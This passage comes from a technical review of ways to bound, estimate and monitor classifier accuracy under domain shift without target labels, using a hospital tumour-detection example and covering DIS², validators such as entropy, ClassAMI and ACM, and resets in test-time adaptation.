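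A bound is much looser than an estimate. If it were 15 points above the true error, a classifier would have to be perfect to meet an 85% accuracy requirement. With full features the gap averaged 28 points, at which even a perfect classifier would fail. Some of the gap comes from small test sets. The smallest had 68 examples, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a fixed margin from an ordinary accuracy estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this on the models without domain-adversarial training, choosing the margin on all but one dataset and testing it on the remaining one. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94% and had the same mean absolute error as DIS², 15.0 points. The advantage of DIS² is therefore smaller than it appears when coverage is compared without the margin. But when adjusted ATC overestimated accuracy,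 it did so by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS².

Target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on shifts with at least 500 target examples, again leaving out domain-adversarial models. They confirmed it for 56% of the shifts with full features and 26% with class scores, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error for each. The other cases were inconclusive. A hospital without labels can't run this test, but it can watch how the critic trains. A critic with too few features was slow to agree with the classifier on the source. A score based on this behaviour was roughly correlated with how far the bound lay above the true error.

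### Why domain-adversarial training weakens the bound

For domain-adversarial models, the class-score version failed in a quarter of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg explain why this was predictable. As with the Ben-David bound, a pair of classifiers can also be used as a domain classifier. In the worked example, guessing "target" where the critic disagrees with h and "source" where it agrees is right on 30% of target patches and 98% of source patches, an average of 64%. In general, the accuracy of this domain classifier is (1 + Δ)/2.

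Domain-adversarial training removes the differences that such a rule would use. If no domain classifier can exceed 55% accuracy on the resulting features, no critic of this kind can have a discrepancy above 10 points. For a classifier with 5% source error, the bound before the sampling term would then fall from 33% to at most 15%, even if the target error had not fallen. The bound can therefore be closer to the true error on average for these models and also less reliable.

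In the extreme case, the earlier alignment that swapped the two classes, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often in both domains. The bound is therefore the source error of 0% plus the sampling term, although the true target error is 100%.

The bound computed on full features held in every domain-adversarial case in the experiment, probably because full features retain differences between the domains that the class scores lose. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, because a critic on the full features would also fail in the swapped-classes example. The average error of the full-feature version also fell from 28 points to 19, as we would expect if alignment had removed some of the differences between the domains.

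The hospital could avoid the problem by bounding the source-only model's error and adding the share of target predictions that adaptation changed. If the source-only bound is 37.8% and adaptation changed 4% of predictions, the adapted model's error is at most 41.8%. Alignment can't invalidate this bound if the source-only bound holds. But the new bound is never lower than the source-only bound, so it can't show an improvement.

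### Getting the critic's training right

A critic has to train on a smooth loss instead of the number of disagreements, because that number changes in jumps and gives no gradient. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, minimising the loss in DIS² may not produce the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The bound can therefore be too low.

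Suppose there are five classes, and one kind of image makes up 8% of the source and 10% of the target. Disagreeing with h on all these images would add two percentage points to the discrepancy, so the best critic disagrees on them. But the DIS² loss compares the score for h's class with the average score of the other four, even though the critic disagrees if any one of the four scores higher than h's class. At the minimum of the loss, the critic gives h's class a probability of about 26% and each of the others about 18%, so it agrees with h and the measured discrepancy omits the two points.

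Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's class. The minimum in the example is at p = 44%, and the other classes can share the remaining 56% in any proportion. The critic correctly disagrees with h if one of them gets most of the 56%, but an even split has the same loss and the critic would still agree with h. The published proof that the new loss is consistent does not appear to cover this case, because it assumes that the critic agrees only when p is above one half. However, training tends to favour whichever alternative class is already ahead, so the even split may matter little in practice.

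In the experiments, the new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial models, the bound failed 13 times with the old loss and 6 times with the new one. The new loss therefore removed some failures but not the underlying problem. With both losses, the bound failed more often than the chosen failure probability when that probability was small. Tumour detection has only two classes, for which the old and new losses are equivalent, so the hospital would gain nothing from switching.

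Marchant and colleagues also tested source-trained models on target images that they had altered slightly to make the bound too low. In one run on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set with half the images altered, the true error was 35.7%, but the bound was 28.5% with the new loss and 20.2% with the old one. The assumption about the critic can therefore fail even without domain-adversarial training, although an ordinary change of scanner is not a deliberate attack like this one.

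### When the domains overlap

The critic is meant to agree with h on source patches and disagree with it on target patches, but these objectives conflict when some target patches closely resemble source patches. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this makes critics more pessimistic than necessary. A classifier with low source error should also do well on target patches that resemble the source, provided the labelling rule is the same.

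Their method trains a domain classifier and multiplies each target patch's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the patch comes from the target. A patch with a probability of 20% then has a fifth of its usual influence. The method assumes that, where the domains overlap, h contributes no more errors on the target than on the source. If the same input can have different correct labels in the two domains, the bound also needs the joint error term.

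On a similar set of benchmarks, plus one text dataset, the class-score version gave these results.

| Models | Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not domain-adversarial | DIS² | 99% | 15.3 |
| Not domain-adversarial | ODD | 93% | 11.9 |
| Domain-adversarial | DIS² | 75% | 8.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | ODD | 73% | 7.4 |

ODD is closer to the true error, but for the first group it failed in almost 7% of cases when the stated failure probability was 1%. A hospital that wants a bound because mistakes are harmful may not consider the extra closeness worth the higher failure rate. For domain-adversarial models, Mishra and Liu point out that alignment can make the domains appear to overlap more than they do. ODD then reduces the critic's disagreement further, which makes the bound too optimistic if alignment failed but does no harm if it succeeded.

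Marchant and colleagues use a corrected loss to look for disagreement that the old training missed, which raises the bound, while Mishra and Liu discourage disagreement that they consider unrealistic, which lowers it. The corrected loss is the safer change for a bound because it doesn't require Mishra and Liu's extra assumption about the overlap.

### Testing for harm with a few examples

A critic can also show whether a shift might be harmful, without giving a figure for the error. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call their test the Detectron. It works as follows:

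1. Train a critic to perform well on the labelled source data and disagree with the deployed classifier on a small target sample.
2. Set aside the target examples on which it disagrees, then train another critic on the rest. Repeat for up to five critics and record the total share of disagreements.
3. Do the same with many fresh source samples of the same size, to see how much disagreement the critics can produce without any shift.
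4. Raise an alarm if the target share is higher than in 95% of the source samples.

The loss weights each target example so lightly that disagreeing on the whole target sample counts for less than getting one more source example right. With ten target examples, each has a weight of 1/11. Critics should therefore disagree only where doing so doesn't reduce their accuracy on the source.

On Camelyon17, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93% on the source to 81% at the new hospital. With ten target patches, the method detected this shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. The shift from CIFAR-10 to its re-collected test set was harder to detect, with detection rates of 37% for ten images and 83% for fifty.

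Marchant and colleagues found that the Detectron's loss has the same kind of flaw as DIS²'s loss. They repeated the heart-disease experiment with five severity levels instead of two classes and measured AUROC, here the probability that a shifted sample gets a higher score than an unshifted one. With ten target patients, the new loss raised AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908. With fifty, AUROC was almost perfect for both losses, at 0.995 and 1.000.

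The Detectron's definition of harm is broader than a loss of accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if classifiers that do well on the source disagree more often on the target. In the earlier square example, one classifier uses stain colour and the other uses cell crowding. Both are perfect on the source, but they disagree on every target patch. The test should raise an alarm for either one, even though the crowding classifier makes no errors at the new hospital.

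The test can also miss real harm when the available classifiers are too simple to represent the true labelling, because all the ones that do well on the source may make the same mistakes on the target. Ginsberg and colleagues note that such classifiers would often do poorly on held-out source data too, which gives the user some warning.

Their experiments used classifiers trained only on the source. To test an adapted classifier, the hospital would have to decide whether to adapt the critics as well. If it did, alignment would restrict how much the critics could disagree, as it does in DIS². Critics trained on the images without alignment could use the differences that alignment removed, but the test might raise an alarm about a new stain that the adapted classifier handles well.

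## Can scores computed without labels pick the best adapted model?

A hospital that adapts its classifier usually ends up with many versions of it, because it can try several adaptation methods, vary their learning rates and loss weights, and save the model at different points in training. To choose the best version, the hospital only needs a score that ranks it first, and doesn't need to estimate or bound each version's error.

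A validator is a score used to choose among adapted models without target labels. The choice matters because the models' accuracy on the target domain varies widely. Yang and colleagues describe one training run in which target accuracy fell by more than 17 points.

### Tuning with the target labels

Choosing settings on held-out source data tends to favour no adaptation at all. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) explains that tuning the weights of the adaptation losses for source accuracy would most likely set them to zero, because unlabelled target data don't improve accuracy on the source. The researchers instead tuned the weights on labelled target data for one pair of domains and kept them for the others. *Minimal-Entropy Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2017) rejected both source data and target labels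 as a basis for tuning and proposed using the entropy of the target predictions, which became a standard validator.

Many researchers have used the target labels to choose their models. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists several groups that did so and notes that their results can be treated as an upper bound on what a method could achieve. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) reports that most papers in the field choose models by target accuracy. A hospital without target labels can't do this, so it should expect lower accuracy than the published figure.

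This practice continues in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for adapting a trained model without the source data. In two of the paper's comparisons, they chose their own model by its nuclear norm but reported each competing method's best accuracy according to the target labels. Their method came first despite this disadvantage, but someone without target labels couldn't count on reaching the accuracies reported for the competing methods.

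One of these comparisons used wildlife-camera photographs from different locations. The unadapted model averaged 29.2%, while five of the six competing methods that adapt without target labels averaged between 22.6% and 28.7%. These five did worse than no adaptation even when target labels were used to choose the model, so a better validator could not have raised them to the unadapted model's average.

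### What the validators measure

Source accuracy is the simplest validator, and relies on the two domains being similar. The entropy validator selects the model with the lowest average entropy on the N target patches,

E = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik log p_ik,

where p_ik is the probability that the model gives to class k for patch i. Mutual information also rewards variety in the predictions:

M = H(p̄) − E,

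where p̄ is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the patches and H is the entropy. The batch nuclear norm, introduced earlier as a way to estimate accuracy, similarly rewards predictions that are both confident and varied.

Suppose the hospital has three candidate models and half of its patches are tumour. The first model is 85% accurate and always 90% confident. The second has collapsed and classifies every patch as normal with 99.9% confidence. The third is also 99.9% confident, but it splits the patches evenly into tumour and normal by stain colour, which is unrelated to tumour here.

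| Candidate | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Mutual information | Scaled nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful model | 85% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Everything normal | 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Divides by stain | 50% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Entropy ranks the useful model last. Mutual information and the nuclear norm rule out the collapsed model, but both select the model that separates the inputs by stain.

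Soft neighbourhood density measures how closely the target examples cluster together. It computes the similarity between each pair of examples, turns each example's similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and averages the entropies of these distributions. A high value means that each example has many close neighbours. With 1,000 patches in two tight, equal clusters, the score is about ln 499 = 6.2. If the network maps every patch to the same point, the score rises to ln 999 = 6.9, so a collapsed model scores higher than one that separates the classes perfectly.

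To compute a clustering score, a standard algorithm such as k-means first groups the model's features. Some scores measure how distinct the groups are. Others, such as ClassAMI, measure how well the groups match the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A model that predicts "normal" for every input gets a ClassAMI of 0, but one whose predictions split the inputs by stain can get 1 if its features also cluster by stain.

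The validator EnsV averages all the candidates' predictions and selects the candidate whose predictions agree most with the average. This works well when the candidates make different mistakes. If seven of ten candidates have collapsed in the same way, EnsV selects one of the seven.

MixVal blends pairs of target images and checks whether the model's predictions for the blends are consistent with its predictions for the originals. Blending images from the same predicted class tests whether that class forms a coherent cluster, while blending images from different predicted classes tests the boundary between them.

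Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target data. It then treats these labels as true, adapts a model back to the source, and measures how many of the original source labels that model recovers. But two mistakes can cancel out. If the classes swap on the way to the target and swap again on the way back, the score is 100% even though every target label is wrong.

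Yang and colleagues combine three measurements in their Transfer Score,

T = −U + C + M / ln K,

where K is the number of classes and M is the mutual information. U measures whether the classifier favours some classes over others. The last layer has a vector of weights for each class, and θ_ij is the angle between the vectors for classes i and j. If the vectors were spread out evenly, every angle would equal θ_K = arccos(−1/(K − 1)), which is 120° for three classes. U is the average squared difference from this ideal:

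U = Σ_{i≠j} (θ_ij − θ_K)² / (K(K − 1)).

C is the Hopkins statistic, which measures whether the target features form clusters:

C = Σ u_i^d / (Σ u_i^d + Σ w_i^d).

Here u_i is the distance from a random point in the feature space to the nearest target example, w_i is the distance from a random target example to its nearest neighbour, and d is the number of features. C is about 0.5 when the features are scattered evenly and close to 1 when they form tight clusters. C can also be close to 1 when there is only one cluster, which is one reason for including the mutual information.

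Yang and colleagues used the Transfer Score to decide when to stop training. They tested seven adaptation methods on three transfers, and compared the saved copy of the model chosen using the score with the last copy saved. The chosen copy was more accurate in 19 of the 21 cases and less accurate in one. FixMatch gained the most, with its accuracy on VisDA rising from 49.2% to 66.6%. But the last copy is easy to beat when accuracy tends to fall late in training. In six direct comparisons, the Transfer Score and ATC, the thresholded confidence estimate, chose copies whose accuracy differed by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

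Scores that rate one model at a time cannot distinguish the two alignment maps described earlier, one of which gets every target label right and the other every label wrong. Both maps produce the same distributions of features and predictions, so they receive the same scores. A validator therefore works only if the candidates' failures affect what it measures.

### What an imperfect ranking is worth

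Suppose the hospital has 100 candidates whose target accuracies are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing with labels would therefore give an accuracy of about 82.5%, which is about 12.5 points higher than choosing at random.

If the validator's scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation ρ with accuracy, the expected gain is

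ρ × 5 × 2.51 points.

The highest score is still 2.51 standard deviations above average, but the accuracy of the model with that score is on average only 2.51ρ standard deviations above average. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the gain is about 6.3 points and the expected accuracy is 76.3%.

The chosen model's accuracy would still vary by about 4.5 points either way. If the source-only model is 75% accurate, the chosen model would be 1.3 points more accurate on average, but less accurate about four times in ten.

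Trying more settings helps, but it helps more when target labels are used to choose among them. With 1,000 candidates, the best is 3.24 standard deviations above average, so selecting with labels gains 16.2 points over the average candidate and selecting with the validator gains 8.1. Extensive tuning on target labels can therefore raise a published result much more than the same amount of tuning would help a hospital that has no target labels.

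The formula also assumes that the relationship between score and accuracy holds for the highest scores. If three of the 100 models had collapsed, the entropy validator would select one of them, however well it ranked the other 97. For this reason, Musgrave and colleagues measure validators with a weighted rank correlation, which gives more weight to models with high scores or high accuracies. On one transfer from photographs to art, entropy had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, but a weighted correlation of 0.25. Models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had nearly the same entropy.

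### What the large comparisons found

Musgrave and colleagues trained ten adaptation methods on 31 transfers between sets of images, with 100 random settings for each method and 20 saved copies per run, which gave them a million copies for comparing validators. For each method, they found the validator with the best weighted correlation, then compared the models they would select using that validator with those they would select using target labels. The average shortfall ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points. These figures somewhat understate the shortfall in practice, because finding the best validator for each method required target labels.

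The best combination was ClassAMI with MCC, a method that trains a model to confuse the classes less often in its target predictions. This combination scored 2.3 points below selection with labels.

MCC beat the source-only model on 30 of the 31 transfers when ClassAMI was used to select the model. DANN beat it on all 31 when target labels were used, but on only 7 with source accuracy, its best validator.

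Selecting models by source accuracy often meant keeping the unadapted model. With DANN on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures, this happened on almost every transfer and missed an average gain of about seven points. Soft neighbourhood density consistently did worse than every other validator.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators on 21 transfers and six adaptation methods, using separate target images for adapting, validating and testing. The table shows the average test accuracy of the chosen models, in per cent, and each validator's rank correlation with accuracy.

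| Basis of selection | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 69.9 | – |
| Clusters matched with predictions (AMI) | 66.3 | 0.62 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 64.5 | 0.36 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3 | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 62.1 | 0.30 |
| Feature distance (MMD) | 51.6 | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5 | −0.15 |

On average, only two of the other 14 validators selected better models than source accuracy did, and both compare clusters with predictions. A source-only model chosen by source accuracy scored 63.5%, and nine of the 15 validators selected adapted models that averaged less than this. The best validator gained 2.8 points over the source-only model, compared with 6.4 points for selection with target labels.

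The best validator also depended on the adaptation method. For MCD, which trains two classifiers and uses their disagreement on the target, models selected by AMI averaged 60.3%, compared with 63.8% for models selected by source accuracy. A hospital would need to know which validator suits its method, and the evidence for that comes from labeled benchmarks.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) covered 51 real transfers across images, text, tables and brain recordings. Its 20 main methods all adapted simple classifiers instead of deep networks. Circular validation had the highest correlation with accuracy, at 0.71, followed by importance weighting at 0.56 and MixVal at 0.34. Entropy, soft neighbourhood density and Deep Embedded Validation were all at 0.06 or below.

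These correlations pool results from different datasets, so they partly reflect that some datasets are easier than others. A hospital has to rank models on a single dataset, where the correlation could be lower. Models that scored close to 1 under circular validation or importance weighting had true accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10% of accuracy when the best label-free validator replaced the target labels. Seven of the 20 methods ranked worse on average than no adaptation, even with the validator that suited each method best.

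Circular validation did well here, but it requires training every candidate twice. Lalou and colleagues left it out of their tests on deep networks for that reason. Musgrave and colleagues also excluded it, partly because it scores whole training runs and so can't be used to decide when to stop one.

### When training has already raised the score

Among models trained to have low entropy, differences in entropy mostly reflect how strongly and how long each was trained to lower it. If too much of this training reduces accuracy, the model with the lowest entropy will be one that was trained too much. The correlation between low entropy and accuracy can then become negative, which makes selecting by entropy worse than chance. In the example with 100 candidates, a correlation of −0.2 would make the selected model 2.5 points less accurate, on average, than one chosen at random.

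Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* that mutual information can be a poor score for choosing among models trained to maximise it. They trained models to classify the source correctly while maximising mutual information on the target, varying the strength of the second objective across five settings. The models chosen by mutual information fell short of the best by 8.0 points on Office-Home, 15.3 on VisDA and 18.9 on DomainNet. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy was −0.21 on VisDA and −0.75 on DomainNet.

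Plots of the features suggest why. Stronger training pushed the target features away from the source clusters, into regions with no labelled examples. A linear classifier can be very confident there because its confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues' repair has three parts. The simplest is to add source accuracy to the score, because mutual information doesn't use the source labels. When they varied the weight of the adaptation loss on Office-Home, the MCC models selected using mutual information were 14.4 points below the best, and those selected using source accuracy were 5.2 points below. Selecting models by the sum of the two, with mutual information rescaled, reduced the gap to 0.5 points.

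Source accuracy alone did not stop the attack, so they also stopped using the adapted model's own classifier to compute mutual information. They train a new two-layer classifier on the source features and use its predictions on the target instead. The resulting score is

ISM = source accuracy + M′ / (2 ln K) + ½,

where M′ is the new classifier's mutual information. In the attack, its choices were 1.7, 1.8 and 0.0 points short of the best on the three benchmarks.

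The last part deals with alignment that has gone too far. When Chen and colleagues trained CDAN on VisDA, target accuracy came close to its peak in the first pass through the data, before the features of the two domains matched. Further training matched them by pulling some target images towards the wrong class. Source accuracy and mutual information did not reveal this, but the misplaced images were unusually sensitive to small changes. The final score, ACM, therefore replaces part of the mutual information with A, the share of target images whose predicted class stays the same after random cropping, flipping, blurring and changes of colour:

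ACM = source accuracy + ½ (A + H(q̄) / ln K),

where q̄ is the new classifier's average prediction.

They tested the scores on a pool of models from four adaptation methods and source-only training. The table shows by how many points the chosen model fell short of the best one.

| Validator | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 24.5 | 66.3 | 3.6 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.8 | 52.1 | 24.0 |
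| Mutual information | 22.9 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 17.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| ClassAMI | 1.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| ISM | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| ACM | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

On VisDA, entropy selected a collapsed model that scored 66 points below the best one available. ACM's choice was never more than two points below the best. Chen and colleagues also used ACM to search for settings automatically, with 50 trials per method. On VisDA, the search improved on a standard library's default settings by 2.8 to 4.8 points.

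ACM's results are the best of any validator here, but they come from the team that designed it, and none of the three large comparisons included it. ACM also has an obvious weakness with methods such as FixMatch, which train a model to give the same answer for altered images. When Chen and colleagues tested similar training on Office-Home, ACM's correlation with accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.92 for models trained on mutual information, but the model it chose was still only 1.4 points short of the best.

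Ericsson and colleagues' results suggest that using the same quantity for training and selection is risky but not always harmful. Feature distance made its worst choices among models trained to reduce that distance. The models it chose there averaged 46.7%, compared with 67.4% for those chosen with labels. The nuclear norm did no worse on models trained to maximise it than on most others. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) uses the distance between average source and target features to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because its training method never optimises such a distance.

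### Keeping the source-only model on the list

A validator always ranks some model first, even if adaptation has made every candidate worse. The hospital should therefore include the source-only model among the candidates, or in that case it will unknowingly replace a better classifier. On the wildlife-camera photographs, keeping the source-only model was the only way to avoid a drop in performance with five of the six methods.

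Including the unadapted model among the candidates helps only if the validator can rank it fairly. Entropy tends to favour adapted models, because many methods lower entropy whether or not they improve accuracy, so a hospital that uses it may install a model that has collapsed. Source accuracy tends to favour the unadapted model, as DANN's results on DomainNet showed, so the hospital may miss a real improvement if it uses that score instead.

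Even a validator with a good record can fail badly. Musgrave and colleagues tested transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, where their source-only model was 57.6% accurate. The best models from a method that maximises the nuclear norm reached 63.3%. ClassAMI was the best validator for that method on the other benchmarks, but the models it selected here averaged 24.8%, even though the source-only model was among the candidates.

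## Can failure be detected while a deployed model keeps adapting?

With test-time adaptation, the hospital's classifier may update itself on every batch of slides, so even if it was accurate when it was chosen, it can become useless within days without anyone changing it. The check therefore has to keep running while the model is in use and work on small batches.

### How adaptation ends in collapse

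Tent makes the model more confident in whichever class it already favours. If the model gives a normal patch a 60% probability of being tumour, the update raises that probability. The update also changes parameters that affect every patch, so the model becomes more likely to classify similar patches in the next batch as tumour, and the next update raises their tumour probability further. Nothing in the objective corrects this drift, which usually ends in model collapse, where the model assigns almost every input to one class or a few.

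In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, and updated the model after every image. Accuracy was 12.4% on the first corruption and 0.7% on the second, and averaged 1.3% over the whole sequence. Restoring the original model before each corruption raised the average to 24.1%, but Tent still collapsed on foggy images in all 100 runs. Three newer methods that also minimise entropy were less predictable. On fog, DeYO fell below 5% accuracy in 66 runs, ReCAP in 33 and SaTeen in 62. Because these runs differed only in their random seed, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

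Predicting one class for almost every input is a warning sign that a model has collapsed, but the predictions alone aren't enough to confirm it. If a classifier calls 60 of 64 patches normal, it may have collapsed, or it may be correctly classifying slides from patients without cancer.

### Deciding when to reset

The simplest defence, a method called RDumb, restores the original model at fixed intervals. In March 2026, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed resetting when predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the raw class scores over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities p̂ with a softmax, and compute

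C = Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k.

C is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when the predictions cover all classes evenly and rises to 0 as they concentrate on one class. The method resets the model when C exceeds its moving average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong pseudo-labels tends to begin, and resets more layers when the excess is larger. After a reset, the moving average restarts from a high value to prevent another immediate reset.

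The method was tested on long streams of gradually changing corruptions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ETA, a version of Tent that skips unreliable images.

| Model | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA without resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with fixed resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with resets based on concentration | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

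The system in the last row also uses a penalty that helps the model recover useful knowledge after a reset, so timing does not explain the whole gain. When tested with another method, ROID, on a single set of streams, the full system reached 21.4% on the hard stream. Resetting at fixed times reduced this to 17.2%, and resetting every layer each time reduced it to 16.0%.

The moving average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, such as a hospital where 90% of patches are normal, but a sudden run of normal patches can still trigger a false alarm. Lim and colleagues found that such alarms can help. In one experiment, they confirmed each reset on a separate batch with balanced classes, where concentrated predictions could only mean the model had failed. When they relaxed this check and allowed more false alarms, accuracy rose. They attribute this to batches dominated by one class, which push even a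 healthy model towards that class. The experiment covered one stream and one adaptation method. If the result holds more widely, frequent resets are useful, but the number of resets is a poor measure of how often the model has failed.

In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues proposed a test that does not depend on which classes are arriving. Their method stores one input for each predicted class. It starts with synthetic images made from the source model and replaces them with target images that the model classifies confidently. From time to time, the current model classifies the whole store again, and the test measures the largest share of stored inputs assigned to any one class. With 1,000 classes, this share is about 0.1% for a healthy model. If the share exceeds 25%, the method restores the source model.

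This test can replace the reset rule in SAR, an adaptation method that normally resets the model when its average entropy gets too low. On a stream that presented one class at a time, SAR's own rule reset the model about 9,000 times per run, each time to a saved copy that had already deteriorated. The new test reset it to the source model three times per run, and average accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%.

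The 25% limit can't work for tumour detection, because with two classes and one stored patch for each, even a working classifier has a share of 50%. The hospital would need to store many patches per class and set a higher limit. The test would also miss swapped classes. Hwang and colleagues tested it only on synthetic corruptions, with 10 to 1,000 classes.

### Estimating accuracy batch by batch

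A model can lose much of its accuracy without collapsing, so the hospital may want a running estimate of accuracy. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) computes one without source data. It classifies each batch once with the full network and ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, then measures how often the dropout versions disagree with the full network. If these versions behave like independently trained networks and are calibrated as a group, the disagreement rate equals the error rate, as in Jiang and colleagues' argument about pairs of training runs.

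Collapse breaks the calibration, because every version confidently gives the same wrong answer. AETTA therefore raises the estimate when predictions are skewed:

estimated error = disagreement rate × (H / ln K)⁻³,

where H is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and K is the number of classes. If the disagreement rate is 20% and the predictions are evenly spread, the estimated error is 20%. If H falls to 70% of its maximum, the estimate rises to 58%.

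Lee and colleagues tested this with six adaptation methods on streams of 15 corruptions. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source accuracy | 14.04 | 22.32 | 26.15 |
| Average confidence | 15.27 | 40.71 | 19.71 |
| Agreement with the source model on altered images | 20.45 | 17.16 | 15.18 |
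| AETTA | 6.00 | 5.74 | 9.24 |

When Tent failed on CIFAR-100-C, the accuracy estimate from average confidence was off by 58 points, and AETTA's estimate was off by 6. AETTA's worst average error on these streams was 19 points, for the adaptation method SoTTA on ImageNet-C. Some error is unavoidable because each batch had 64 images, and the accuracy of a 70% accurate model varies by almost six points between batches of that size by chance.

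The correction assumes that the classes should be evenly spread, so skewed data is a problem here too. If a classifier confidently and correctly calls 90% of patches normal, H is only 47% of its maximum, and the correction multiplies the disagreement rate by almost ten. A disagreement rate of 5% would then give an estimated error of 48%. If the dropout versions agree on every input, the disagreement rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect.

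Lee and colleagues used the estimates to reset models whose accuracy seemed to be falling. Averaged over the six methods, accuracy rose by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for resetting at the exact moments when the corruption changed. Most of the gain came from Tent, which rose by 36.8 points, and EATA, a relative of ETA, which rose by 48.6. Three methods that were more stable each lost between 5.0 and 6.0 points from resetting. These resets discarded everything the model had learned, whereas Lim and colleagues used partial resets. This difference may be why unnecessary resets did more harm here.

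### When adaptation makes accuracy more predictable

Adaptation has made most checks in the earlier sections less reliable, but it can strengthen agreement-on-the-line, in which models' agreement and accuracy follow matching straight lines. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared many network architectures before and after adaptation in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. On Camelyon17, where the pattern had failed, Tent raised the R² of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97 and of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97. The table shows the mean absolute errors of ALine-D, which estimates accuracy from the agreement line, with ATC for comparison.

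| Shift | ALine-D before adaptation | ALine-D after Tent | ATC after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.77 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 0.88 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 4.57 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.46 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2.82 | 2.96 | 5.44 |

A simple model suggests why. Suppose that two classes form bell curves with opposite means, and that the shift multiplies the means by α and the spread by γ without changing any directions. For every linear classifier,

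Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy),

so all the classifiers fall on one line. Kim and colleagues checked whether real features meet this condition when noise corrupts CIFAR-10 images. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised the cosine similarity between source and target class means, which is 1 when they point the same way, from 0.69 to 0.99. For the covariances, it rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The simple model predicted a slope of 0.751 for the adapted networks, and the fitted slope was 0.758. This explains the accuracy line, but the theory does not yet explain why the agreement line matches it.

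Target accuracy can be low even when a linear relationship with source accuracy makes it predictable. On one ImageNet-C corruption, the models followed this relationship closely after adaptation but were still about 40 percentage points less accurate than on the source.

The line also helps with choosing settings. If models adapted by the same method with different settings all lie on one rising line, the one with the best source accuracy also has the best target accuracy. Kim and colleagues varied Tent's learning rate, batch size, number of steps or network on Camelyon17. Selecting the model with the best source accuracy always came within 1.4 points of the best choice, while selecting by mutual information fell more than 46 points short for learning rate and for batch size. Selecting by source accuracy was less reliable on ImageNet-C, where models with very small learning rates did not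 follow the line and the chosen learning rate gave accuracy 9.7 points below the best. Different adaptation methods have different lines, so comparing methods requires an accuracy estimate for each.

The hospital would need several models and some source data, though 5% of the original source data gave nearly the same results. The effect is weaker for networks without batch normalisation and for T3A, which adapts only the final classifier. Because the lines summarise whole test sets, they are better suited to choosing a method in advance than to catching a sudden failure.

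### An alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for a model in use. It compares the model's average error since deployment with the source-only model's error on source data, and goes off when

L_t > U + ε.

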